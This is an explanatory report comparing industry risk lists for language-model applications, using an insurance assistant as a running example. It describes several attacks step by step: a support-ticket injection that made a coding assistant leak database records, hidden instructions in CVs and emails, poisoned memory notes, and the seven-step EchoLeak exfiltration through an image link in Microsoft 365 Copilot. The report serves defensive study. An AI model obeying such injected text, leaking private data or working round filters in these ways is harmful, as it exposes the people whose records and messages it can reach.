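# Manipulation of deployed language models and leaks of sensitive information: what industry risk lists say and what the evidence shows

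## How a deployed language model handles data, and what a risk list is

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies build these models into customer-service assistants, coding tools and software that searches a company's own documents. These products handle a lot of private text, and they respond to instructions in ordinary language, whoever wrote them. People can therefore manipulate a model into behaving in ways its operator did not intend, and private information can reach people who have no right to see it.

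Security bodies and companies publish risk lists, which catalogue these dangers. The most prominent is the Top 10 for LLM Applications (LLM means large language model). OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, released the latest edition in August 2026 and describes it as the work of hundreds of AI security experts.

To judge such a list, readers need some knowledge of where data enters and leaves a working system, and following one product is the easiest way to get it. Suppose an insurance company wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about their policies and claims.

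### From training text to a working assistant

The insurer will probably license or download a model and adapt it rather than train one from scratch. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, notes that separate organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application. So the insurer will run a model whose training text it has probably never seen.

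Pretraining begins with a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Barberá (2025) describes the steps in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, a guide for the European Data Protection Board's expert programme. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each token a number. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and produces a probability for every token that could come next. A formula called the loss measures how far this prediction is from the token that actually came next. The training program then calculates how much each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions) contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats thousands or millions of times.

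The usual loss is cross-entropy. For a single token it equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss across the whole collection. The formula is the same whether a token follows from a rule of grammar or is part of somebody's phone number, so raising the probability of the exact digits also lowers the loss. This is how a model can memorise a passage.

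The collections contain things that nobody meant to publish. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis of the December 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a public store of web pages that several AI developers train on. The archive held about 12,000 working passwords and API keys (codes that one program uses to log in to another), and 63% of them appeared on more than one page.

Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on chosen examples. The model's developer uses it to turn a raw text predictor into something that answers questions helpfully and refuses some of them. The insurer may then fine-tune the model again on its own records, such as a few thousand old customer emails with good replies. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning changes the same weights that encode what the model learned in pretraining, rather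 than adding a filter on top of a finished model. Names and claim numbers in those emails can therefore end up in the model unless the insurer removes them first. Mireshghallah and Li think researchers worry too much about memorised web text and consider fine-tuning more serious, because it uses small datasets and goes over them more times.

Once training ends, the model's weights stay fixed. When a customer types a question, the insurer's software assembles a block of text for the model, containing the insurer's instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the new message. Often the software also searches a store of policies and claim files and adds whatever looks relevant, a step called retrieval. The context window is all the text the model has available when it answers. The hidden context is the part the customer is not meant to see, such as the system prompt. Context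 windows have grown quickly, from 8,192 tokens in the original GPT-4 to a million in GPT-4.1 in 2025, so a customer's entire file now fits easily.

The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. Lin distinguishes between the probabilities a model has learned and any one sample of its output. This distinction matters for testing because a sentence that appears once in a hundred attempts will probably not appear in a single trial.

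Some assistants can also act through tool calls, which are outputs that the surrounding software treats as commands, such as a request to look up a claim or send an email. The software carries out each command and adds the result to the context window. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, lists databases, document collections, outside services and records of past sessions among the data sources they access. These assistants act with permissions that somebody has delegated to them.

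Information can leave the insurer's system in the answer shown to the customer or in a tool call, such as one that sends an email to the wrong address. It can also leave through the logs that the insurer and its model supplier keep of each conversation, which an attacker could break into without using the model. Logs are sometimes used to train models. Mireshghallah and Li found in September 2025 that the big consumer services trained on free users' conversations unless those users opted out, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not train on business customers' data by default.

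### What sits in the weights and what sits in the context window

Lin distinguishes between information encoded in the weights, information in the context window, and information the product keeps in outside stores such as logs, user profiles and document collections. The contents of an outside store affect an answer only when software copies them into the context window. If an assistant seems to remember last month's conversation, it is usually because the product saved some notes and pasted them back in, not because the weights changed.

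Suppose a customer asks about a burst pipe and the assistant replies with details of a neighbour's claim. Retrieval may have fetched the wrong file. In that case the context window contained the text word for word, the assistant could leak only what the software had put there for that conversation, and the insurer can fix the fault by checking the customer's permissions before the search. But the details may instead have come from the fine-tuning emails. Any other customer might then receive the same reply, and permission checks on the files would not help, because the details are in the weights, which don't store each record separately. To be sure of removing the claim, the insurer would have to retrain the model without it. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that need less computation and adjust the weights to cancel a record's influence, but offer weaker guarantees.

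Weights are also an unreliable source. Lin describes what they hold as a lossy compression of the training data, and most output recombines patterns from many texts. If asked for the neighbour's claim number, the model might reproduce it exactly or invent one of the right length. By contrast, the model can simply copy text that is in its context window.

A reply can reveal personal information without copying any text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from inference, which it defines as deriving a personal attribute from clues in the text at hand. A person reading an assistant's reply can also make such inferences. For example, if an assistant turns down every Tuesday morning for a meeting and proposes a café next to the hospital, the recipient may guess at an illness that the assistant never mentioned.

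*InferPriv* (2026) measured this effect with assistants that held sensitive facts about a user and had to write routine replies to someone else. Because a recipient can guess correctly by luck, each test had a matching control in which the assistant held no such facts. Recipients could infer substantially more from indirect cues than the assistants stated outright. Instructions to protect the user's privacy reduced both kinds of leak but did not eliminate leaks through inference. A filter that scans replies for forbidden words would miss much of what leaks this way.

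### Manipulation and exposure

Manipulation makes the model do something its operator did not intend. Exposure means that information reaches a person who is not entitled to it. The NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, has near equivalents, defined as attackers' goals. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes a system act against its purpose, to the attacker's advantage. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information, which may be training text, model weights or documents the system can access. The taxonomy covers only attacks, so it excludes design flaws such as a faulty search that returns a neighbour's claim, although this is also an exposure.

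Manipulation can expose sensitive information, but it doesn't always. A customer who talks the assistant into promising a payout that the policy excludes has learned nothing secret. Manipulation did cause exposure in a case that the security firm General Analysis published in 2025 and that Mireshghallah and Li retell. A programmer's AI assistant was connected to a database on the hosting service Supabase and had very broad privileges there. A malicious user planted instructions for the assistant in a support ticket. The assistant followed the instructions, read private records and wrote them back into the ticket, where the user could see them without having to steal a password.

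Vassilev and colleagues explain that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The system prompt, a customer's message and a retrieved web page all arrive as tokens in one sequence, and nothing in that arrangement forces the model to treat one passage as an instruction and another as data. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with input that makes a model act against its developer's intentions. The injection is indirect when the input arrives in a document, web page or message, as it did in the support ticket. SQL injection, which web programmers have known about for decades, is a similar flaw in which text from an untrusted source runs as a database command.

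How much a successful injection exposes depends on what the assistant can reach. Mireshghallah and Li, following the programmer Simon Willison, point to the combination of access to private data, contact with untrusted text and a way to send information out. The assistant in the Supabase case had all three. If it had been allowed to read only the ticket it was handling, the injection could have exposed little.

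Leaked information can also help an attacker manipulate a model. An attacker who obtains the system prompt knows which rules to work around, and one who learns the model's weights and architecture can mount stronger attacks.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by which parts of the system they can access. An ordinary customer of the insurer can only send queries. Someone who edits a web page that the assistant will later retrieve controls a resource. Someone who plants text where a developer will collect it for pretraining controls a small part of the training data. A person who can alter the weights, for instance through a public fine-tuning service, controls the model.

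### What a risk list is for

A risk list names and describes each of these possibilities, and often suggests countermeasures. Volunteer communities write some of the lists. OWASP (2026), in a September announcement about its AI security project, reported that the community had more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn, welcomed the security companies F5 and WitnessAI as sponsors, and presented a directory of AI security products. Standards bodies write other lists, sometimes with company staff. Two employees of Cisco, which sells networking and security products, co-wrote NIST's list. One of them, Hyrum Anderson, says that taxonomies organise what people know about attacks and make it easier to work together in a fast-moving field.

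Vendors therefore help define the dangers they sell protection against, which is a good reason to compare the lists with evidence from other sources. The lists can still be accurate, since people who defend systems for a living see many attacks.

OWASP addresses its list to developers, software architects, security teams and the executives in charge of security. A developer can use it as a checklist while designing a product. Auditors may want the same material in a different order. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue, the AI Vulnerability Database, that arranges risks by effect for auditors and by stage of development for developers. Buyers mostly encounter the lists through compliance work. OWASP maps its entries to other security frameworks, so the insurer can ask a supplier how it handles each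 entry and keep the answers with its other compliance records. This use does not make a list legally binding, and NIST states that its own guidance is voluntary.

Krawczyk and colleagues separate catalogues of weaknesses from incident databases and from lists of attackers' techniques, such as MITRE ATLAS. A catalogue of weaknesses records what can go wrong, while an incident database records what did go wrong and who was harmed. Neither shows how often prompt injection succeeds against company assistants, because that would require the number of successes and the number of attempts, and Krawczyk and colleagues note that many attacks go unreported. The number of recorded cases also depends on whether one counts reports or incidents. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports, which described 1,366 distinct incidents.

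A risk can rank high on a list even when few recorded incidents involve it. OWASP's 2026 ranking puts prompt injection first despite its few recorded incidents. The ranking gives practitioners' votes three times the weight of incident data, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026).

The categories are also a poor guide to harm. "Sensitive information disclosure" covers the leak of one phone number or a whole customer database. Vassilev and colleagues define risk by both the threat of an event and its severity, and they decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the use. OWASP's list has the same ten headings for an assistant that can only quote the insurer's opening hours and for one that can open medical claims.

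## The attack categories in the main risk lists

The ten entries in OWASP's list include attacks such as prompt injection, design mistakes such as excessive agency, and misinformation, a bad outcome that can occur without an attacker. The table below gives the 2026 order beside each entry's 2025 rank, and its last column shows where each weakness mainly arises. Its definitions condense those in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, an article in SC Media and OWASP's 2025 pages. An adapter, in the supply chain entry, is a small file of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, and retrieval software compares embeddings to find text relevant to a question.

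| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | What it covers | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | Model |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The system exposes confidential, regulated or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel | Both |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs | Application |
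| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Someone tampers with a model, dataset, adapter or software component from outside the company | Both |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone manipulates training or embedding data to plant weaknesses, backdoors or biases | Model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Users can trigger so much computation that they cause outages or huge bills, or copy the model | Application |
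| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong output looks credible enough to influence a person or another program | Model |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | Users obtain instructions, tool descriptions or other material meant only for the model | Application |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the retrieval store let attackers plant or extract information | Application |
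| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | Application |

Two of the entries cover risks in both the model and the application. The insurer's assistant can leak a neighbour's claim from its weights or from a retrieved file, and an attacker can tamper with a model file or with the ordinary software around it.

Developers can't always fix a weakness where it arises. Prompt injection exploits the model, but OWASP's main advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine, is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo explains in a ReversingLabs article that programmers have a standard defence against SQL injection, the parameterised query, but no equivalent for the context window, so each countermeasure makes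 an attack less likely to succeed without eliminating the risk.

The same advice is behind the rise of excessive agency, although not everybody accepts it. Larry Maccherone, who runs the software firm Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and close its own security gaps, and that restricting it could leave a company less secure. His argument assumes that the system can repair itself reliably. An insurer gains nothing by letting an assistant delete policies if the assistant only has to look them up.

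In the 2026 edition, OWASP also defined the list's scope for the first time. According to Invicti, the list covers a model that works as a component inside an application. A separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers a model that acts, using tools and a memory that lasts between sessions. The two lists overlap in practice, since excessive agency is largely about acting and now ranks third on the list for components. An insurer that lets its assistant pay claims would need both lists.

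### How the entries changed between 2023 and 2026

Sensitive information disclosure was sixth in the first edition of the OWASP list, published in August 2023, and moved up to second in the 2025 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. Some summaries wrongly say it was second from the beginning. Steve Wilson, who leads the project, told the magazine that developers often assumed a model would protect private data by itself, and that repeated incidents had shown otherwise.

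OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* is a very broad entry. It covers health records, passwords and legal documents, as well as a company's algorithms and training methods. Its examples range from private data negligently included in training to one user receiving another user's details. The entry therefore covers both leaks from the model's weights and leaks from its context window, which need different remedies.

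The poisoning category has widened too. Training data poisoning was third in the 2023 edition, according to CrowdStrike's summary. By 2025 the entry had become data and model poisoning, which OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines as manipulation of pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding data. Embedding data usually sits in a retrieval store, not in the model's weights, so an administrator can remove a poisoned document by deleting it. The 2026 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses also covers poisoned retrieval results, according to SC Media. A document planted in the insurer's claim store could therefore fall under either entry.

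Model theft had its own entry in 2023, in tenth place, but not in 2025. The 2026 list mentions copying a model only under unbounded consumption, which Infosecurity Magazine describes as excessive and uncontrolled use that can disrupt a service, run up costs or let attackers clone the model. This grouping makes some sense because copying a model through its answers takes many queries, so a query quota hinders both copying and attempts to run up a large bill. The category fits theft of the weights file much less well, since the thief need not send the model any queries.

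System prompt leakage entered the OWASP list in 2025, in seventh place, after incidents in which instructions meant to be secret leaked and OWASP's community asked for its inclusion. In 2026, OWASP widened the category and renamed it hidden context exposure. According to Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, it includes developers' instructions, retrieved policies, user roles, permission rules and descriptions of the tools a model can call. Invicti reports that OWASP grades such exposure from informative to critical. A leaked instruction to be polite does little harm, but a leaked tool description may show an attacker which command to target. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover the hidden context, so they should keep passwords out of it and enforce permissions elsewhere.

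A risk's rank depends on the other nine, so a change in rank is weak evidence about whether the danger itself grew or shrank. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth in 2026 even though its scope expanded. The entry now covers chat windows that automatically load outside content mentioned in a model's answer, because loading it can send private data to whoever runs the outside server. Unbounded consumption climbed four places, more than any other entry, although Invicti names excessive agency, which climbed three, as the biggest climber.

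### MITRE ATLAS

OWASP describes the flaws in a product, while ATLAS, a catalogue from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes what an attacker does to it. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders move through computer networks. Each column in ATLAS is a tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, and lists the techniques for achieving that aim.

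ATLAS has 16 tactics. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* traces 14 of them to ATT&CK. These tactics carry over because intruders steal passwords and move through networks in much the same way whether the target is a language model or a payroll system. The other two are AI model access, which ranges from sending queries to holding the weights, and AI attack staging, which covers preparations such as training a copy of the target or building a backdoor.

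ATLAS would divide the Supabase attack described in the previous section into stages, in which the attacker planted an instruction, had the assistant collect private records and got them out through the support ticket. OWASP's headings would instead focus on weaknesses in the product, whose assistant obeyed text in a ticket and had far broader database privileges than it needed. A team that watches for attacks in progress would probably prefer the stages, while OWASP's version would be more useful to a developer designing the assistant.

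The May 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS lists 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). CyberDefenders counts about 170 including sub-techniques, along with 57 case studies. The training company EC-Council reports 170 techniques and 35 mitigations, so comparisons between sources depend on whether their counts include sub-techniques. The catalogue has grown fast, from 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) to 84 techniques and 42 case studies by that November (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*). MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, so the May counts are probably out of date.

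More entries don't necessarily mean more attacks, because a catalogue will grow when many companies look for techniques, even if attackers do nothing new. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques to a project involving 16 organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and several security vendors.

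The case studies also vary as evidence. Some are real attacks on real systems, as CyberDefenders describes them, but others are exercises. In one of the attacks, in 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay fed it coordinated abuse, which it learned to repeat, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. In one of the exercises, Microsoft's own staff attacked an internal model. An exercise shows that a technique works against a real product, but not how often criminals use it. MITRE partly addresses this by labelling each technique's maturity. The lowest level, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research setting.

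### NIST's taxonomy

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (AI 100-2 E2025) sorts attacks by whether they happen during training or deployment, and by the attacker's goal, access to the system and knowledge of it.

Besides the integrity violations and privacy compromises described earlier, the taxonomy includes the goal of availability breakdown, in which the attacker makes a service slow or useless. For generative systems it adds misuse enablement, in which someone gets around the restrictions a developer has put on a model's use. This category includes jailbreaks. A customer who persuades the insurer's assistant to write malware has defeated a restriction, even if they haven't accessed anyone's data or damaged the service.

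Attacks vary in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. If the insurer's supplier reports that a defence held against testers who could only type questions, the result doesn't cover an attacker who has the weights. Any attacker can get the weights if they are publicly available to download.

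NIST's taxonomy defines attacks more exactly than OWASP's list does, but it is less help in deciding what to do first because it doesn't rank them. NIST also states that its terms and definitions are not exhaustive. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes this point in arguing for its own framework.

### Cisco's framework and its case against ATLAS

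Chang and colleagues published Cisco's framework in December 2025. It contains 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Cisco leaves out a fourth level, procedures, which would hold the exact steps and tools of each attack, because these change too quickly. The company has added separate lists of 22 supply chain threats and 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

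Cisco's framework differs most from the other lists in covering harmful content. It includes 25 kinds, from hate speech and weapons instructions to profanity and unauthorised medical advice, and they make up more than a fifth of its sub-techniques. Chang and colleagues argue that attacks and harmful output belong together because an attacker may use a jailbreak to get such output. The combination is less useful to someone interested in leaks, because the framework has one content category for all personal, medical and payment card data, compared with 18 for toxic or dangerous material and hacking.

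A comparison table in the report gives Cisco's framework a "yes" on all seven dimensions that its authors chose. ATLAS gets a "yes" for AI security, a "partial" for the life cycle and the supply chain, and a "no" for content safety, attacks through images and sound, systems with several agents or tools, and unified integration. Cisco sells AI security products and is promoting a rival framework, which the report calls "the most comprehensive AI threat taxonomy to date". The table has no scoring rule that an outsider could apply.

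The verdict on tools was already out of date when Cisco published it. MITRE had added techniques for AI agents in September 2025, working with the security company Zenity. The verdict also conflicted with a table on Cisco's own website that month, which matched attacks through connected tools to an ATLAS technique called LLM Plugin Compromise. ATLAS may still have had gaps in how it treated several agents working together, but "no" was too harsh for a column that also covered tools.

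Chang and colleagues also object that ATLAS relies on documented attacks instead of looking ahead. The "feasible" label counts against this, since ATLAS accepts techniques that have only worked in research. Still, someone must have shown that a technique works before ATLAS includes it. That requirement is a strength for a company deciding where to spend money, because a list of every imaginable attack would do little to help it choose between them.

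The complaint that ATLAS doesn't prescribe controls is stronger. ATLAS offered 32 mitigations by November 2025, but it isn't a programme for managing security, and a company would need other guidance on who must approve a new tool or how to audit it. Cisco's first release does little to fill that gap, since Cisco says it has not yet comprehensively mapped its objectives to preventive and corrective controls. Cisco is also right that ATLAS has little on harmful content, for which the best matches on Cisco's website were general headings such as harm to users and harm to reputation.

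NIST's taxonomy gets only "partial" for AI security in the same table, although two Cisco employees helped to write it.

Model providers also publish guidance. Chang and colleagues summarize Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) as covering data poisoning, prompt injection, model theft or tampering, and insecure output. They credit companies such as Google with practical knowledge from running AI systems at scale, but object that much of the method behind such guidance is private and that the guidance often suits the provider's own products best. Google's list overlaps heavily with OWASP's but gives more prominence to model theft, which is unsurprising for a company with valuable models.

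### One attack under several names

Companies that must report against more than one framework use a crosswalk, a table that matches the headings of one list to those of another. The 2026 Top 10 has one as an appendix, which Invicti describes as covering nine external frameworks with fixed version numbers. The nine include three other OWASP projects, ATLAS, and two NIST documents about managing AI risk, but not NIST's taxonomy of attacks. OWASP's larger *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks.

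The table below lists each attack with the matching heading from each risk list. Where a list has no separate heading for an attack, the table gives the closest one.

| Attack | OWASP 2026 | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Prompt injection | LLM prompt injection | Direct and indirect prompt injection | Direct and indirect prompt injection, under goal hijacking |
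| Jailbreak | Prompt injection | LLM jailbreak | Direct prompting attack, for misuse | Jailbreak |
| Data poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Poison training data | Data poisoning | Training data poisoning, under feedback loop manipulation |
| Tampered model files | Supply chain | AI supply chain compromise | Model poisoning | Backdoors and trojans, under supply chain compromise |
| Extraction of training data | Sensitive information disclosure | LLM data leakage | Data extraction, a privacy attack | Training data exposure, under data privacy violations |
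| Membership inference | Sensitive information disclosure (closest) | Exfiltration via AI inference API | Membership inference, a privacy attack | Membership inference, under data privacy violations |
| Model inversion | Sensitive information disclosure (closest) | Exfiltration via AI inference API | Data reconstruction, a privacy attack | Model inversion, under model theft |
| Model extraction | Unbounded consumption | Exfiltration via AI inference API | Model extraction, a privacy attack | Model extraction, under model theft |

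All four lists cover prompt injection, poisoning and compromised suppliers. The four organisations used different methods, so their agreement is decent evidence that these categories are real, though weaker than it might seem because the lists' writers read and cite one another.

The lists define prompt injection differently. OWASP's definition covers any input that changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intention, including jailbreaks and accidental cases caused by legitimate users. ATLAS and Cisco list jailbreaks separately. In September 2025, however, Cisco's website matched hate speech, malicious software and social engineering to OWASP's prompt injection entry. A model can produce hate speech in reply to an innocent question, without any injection, so a company that used this mapping to count incidents would record far more prompt injection than had occurred.

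The privacy attacks are even harder to match across the lists. Training data extraction gets a model to reproduce text it memorised, membership inference only establishes whether a particular record was in the data, and model inversion reconstructs or infers training data from outputs. OWASP puts all three under one broad heading. Its 2025 disclosure entry also confusingly describes inversion as something that happens after training data has leaked. Its example is a 2019 attack in which the attackers copied an email filter's model and so got messages past the filter. This is mainly model extraction, and it could succeed without exposing anyone's private records.

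Cisco's framework puts inversion under model theft, although the attacker is after the data. It also lists the sub-technique "sensitive data reconstruction" under model theft but "training data exposure" under privacy violations, so two analysts could both follow the framework and file the same leaked phone number in different places. Chang and colleagues also use the framework's code AITech-1.3 inconsistently, for prompt injection across several agents in the body of the report and for goal manipulation in the appendix.

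The poisoning categories in OWASP's and Cisco's lists have a similar problem. Cisco puts "knowledge base poisoning" under training data poisoning, even though a knowledge base may be a store of documents that the model never trained on.

Some exposures fall outside several lists. OWASP's disclosure entry applies even without an attacker, so it covers a faulty search that returns a neighbour's claim. ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy have no natural heading for such a fault. Leaks through inference fit none of the lists well. Cisco mentions inferred information in its category for personal data, but no heading in the crosswalk describes an assistant that reveals a secret by implication.

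Only OWASP ranks its entries. The other catalogues are longer and more detailed, but they give readers dozens of techniques and little guidance on which to worry about. Chang and colleagues criticize OWASP for stopping at ten entries and for giving too little detail on how attacks appear in practice. The limit is a drawback because each new entry has to replace or absorb an old one, but a hundred unranked techniques would be hard to work through in a design meeting.

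### Model extraction and distillation

Model extraction means copying a model's abilities through its outputs. It differs from training data extraction, which recovers material the model learned from, and from stealing the weights, which requires a break-in and yields an exact copy.

An older ATLAS description, preserved by the threat-information project MISP, explains how an attacker can copy a model. The attacker sends many inputs to the target model and records its outputs. The attacker then trains a separate model offline on these pairs, using the target's outputs as the correct answers, until the new model behaves much like the target.

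If the service returns only text, the copier can train with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Some services also reveal the original model's probabilities, which give the copier more information per query. The copier can then use the loss −Σ *q*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), where *q*(*v*) is the original's probability for token *v*, *p*(*v*) is the copy's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. For example, if a claims model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "decline" 0.4, the text answer might be only "approve", while the probabilities show that the case was close.

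A 2020 internal exercise at Microsoft, recounted by CyberDefenders, shows how attackers can use a copy of a model. The target was a model that automatically granted requests for cloud computing resources. Without touching its code, Microsoft's testers queried it until they could build a working copy. They then searched the copy for inputs it handled wrongly, which let them make mistakes unobserved. When they submitted the inputs they had found to the real model, it approved resources it should have refused.

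Training one model on the outputs of another is usually called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Distillation is called model extraction when the original model's owner has not agreed to it. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

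Distillation is not illegal in itself, Reuters noted in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), though the terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing products. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have been catching up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

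OWASP suggests limiting the number of requests from a single source. This would slow one person trying to copy a model, but it would do much less against a company that can spread its queries over thousands of accounts that each look like an ordinary customer's.

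## Manipulation through text the model reads

In SQL injection, untrusted text runs as a database command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. When a customer types a claim number into a form on the insurer's website, the site sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the customer's text separately. The database interprets the command before it fills the blank, so it treats whatever the customer typed as a value to look up.

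A language model has no blank of this kind. Tokens 1 to 400 might be the insurer's instructions and tokens 401 to 450 a customer's message, but the model uses them all in the same calculation of the next token's probabilities. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the system prompt priority. However, the markers are also tokens, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey a customer who contradicts the insurer.

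SQL injection peaked around 2010 and became rare once better defaults spread. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks leads web programmers to expect an equally complete fix for prompt injection, which may never come.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

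In direct injection, the attacker is the person using the assistant. Suppose the insurer's system prompt forbids the assistant to promise payouts, and a customer sends a message written to look like a correction from the claims department. The software places the message after the system prompt, and the model continues the combined text. If the message makes a promise probable enough, the assistant promises the payout.

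An attacker using indirect injection may have no access to the assistant. David C gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate adds an instruction to approve the CV and hides it from human readers. The software copies all the CV's text, including the hidden instruction, into the context window, and the model returns an approval. The recruiter sees a good score and has no reason to suspect the CV.

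A single indirect attack can also reach many assistants. Anthropic describes a case in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a document of test results that accompanied the model in 2026. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions for an assistant to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send it to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target, and every assistant that summarises one of those inboxes will read the instructions.

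Prompt injection works against the developer's intentions, whereas a jailbreak gets the model to do something it was trained to refuse. A customer who persuades the insurance assistant to write a poem about football has overridden the insurer's instructions, but this is not a jailbreak because models are not trained to refuse poems. Someone who gets a model with no system prompt to write malware by presenting the request as fiction has jailbroken it without overriding any developer's instructions.

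The distinction matters for defence, even though OWASP puts both under one heading. A filter that looks for dangerous content has some chance of catching malware in a jailbroken model's answer. It is much less likely to stop an assistant from forwarding a month of messages, because forwarding is a normal task for an email assistant and is wrong here only because of who asked for it.

Models trained to refuse harmful requests don't always do so. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, 61 malicious coding requests ten times each. Without the additional safeguards it might have in use, the model refused 90.3% of the time. In another test, someone kept rewording a request for a list of political supporters with fabricated identities. The model refused every time, but while refusing, it described how to construct such a list.

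The number of successful jailbreaks therefore depends partly on what counts as one. Counting every forbidden answer gives a higher total than counting only answers that help to cause harm. In the system card for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that breaking the models' cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, the company replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, SecurityWeek reported. Researchers also use jailbreaks to get models to reproduce training text.

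### Images, memory and trusted channels

OWASP's 2026 entry covers instructions that enter the context window through images and audio files, as well as through chat messages and web pages. These instructions can work even if a person can't see or read them. A model that accepts pictures converts them into numbers that it processes alongside the text, so writing inside a photograph of a damaged car could affect the insurer's assistant just as a sentence in an email could. A filter that scans only text would miss it. Invicti calls this route increasingly viable and mostly undefended.

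Injected text can also outlast the conversation in which it arrived. If an injected instruction gets an assistant to save a false note for later sessions, such as a new bank account number for a repair firm, the software will add the note to later context windows as though it were the assistant's own record. The same can happen when an assistant writes to a shared document store. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, points out that one successful injection can then compromise every later session that reads from the store, even after the original conversation is closed.

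The entry also describes text that an attacker plants in a channel the company trusts, such as a feedback form or a bug tracker. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, quotes OWASP's description, in which the model acts with elevated credentials and takes "actions the attacker could not perform directly", such as copying private code or the contents of a database. The Supabase attack followed this pattern, with a support ticket as the trusted channel.

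### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of indirect injection in a major office product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions, and more than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024. Researchers at the company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and built a working demonstration. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how it worked. Every one of the following conditions had to hold:

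1. An outsider could put text where Copilot would read it. Sending an email to an employee was enough.
2. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let the email through, because the researchers had worded it as an ordinary business request to a human reader.
3. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and retrieval placed the email in the same context window as internal documents.
4. Copilot could read the emails and files that the employee could read.
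5. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote confidential details into a web address in its answer.
6. A second filter, which removed links to outside sites, did not recognise the format of this one.
7. The chat window automatically tried to load an image from the address, and the request carried the details with it. A browser rule allowed requests only to approved sites, but an approved Microsoft service passed this one on to the attacker's server.

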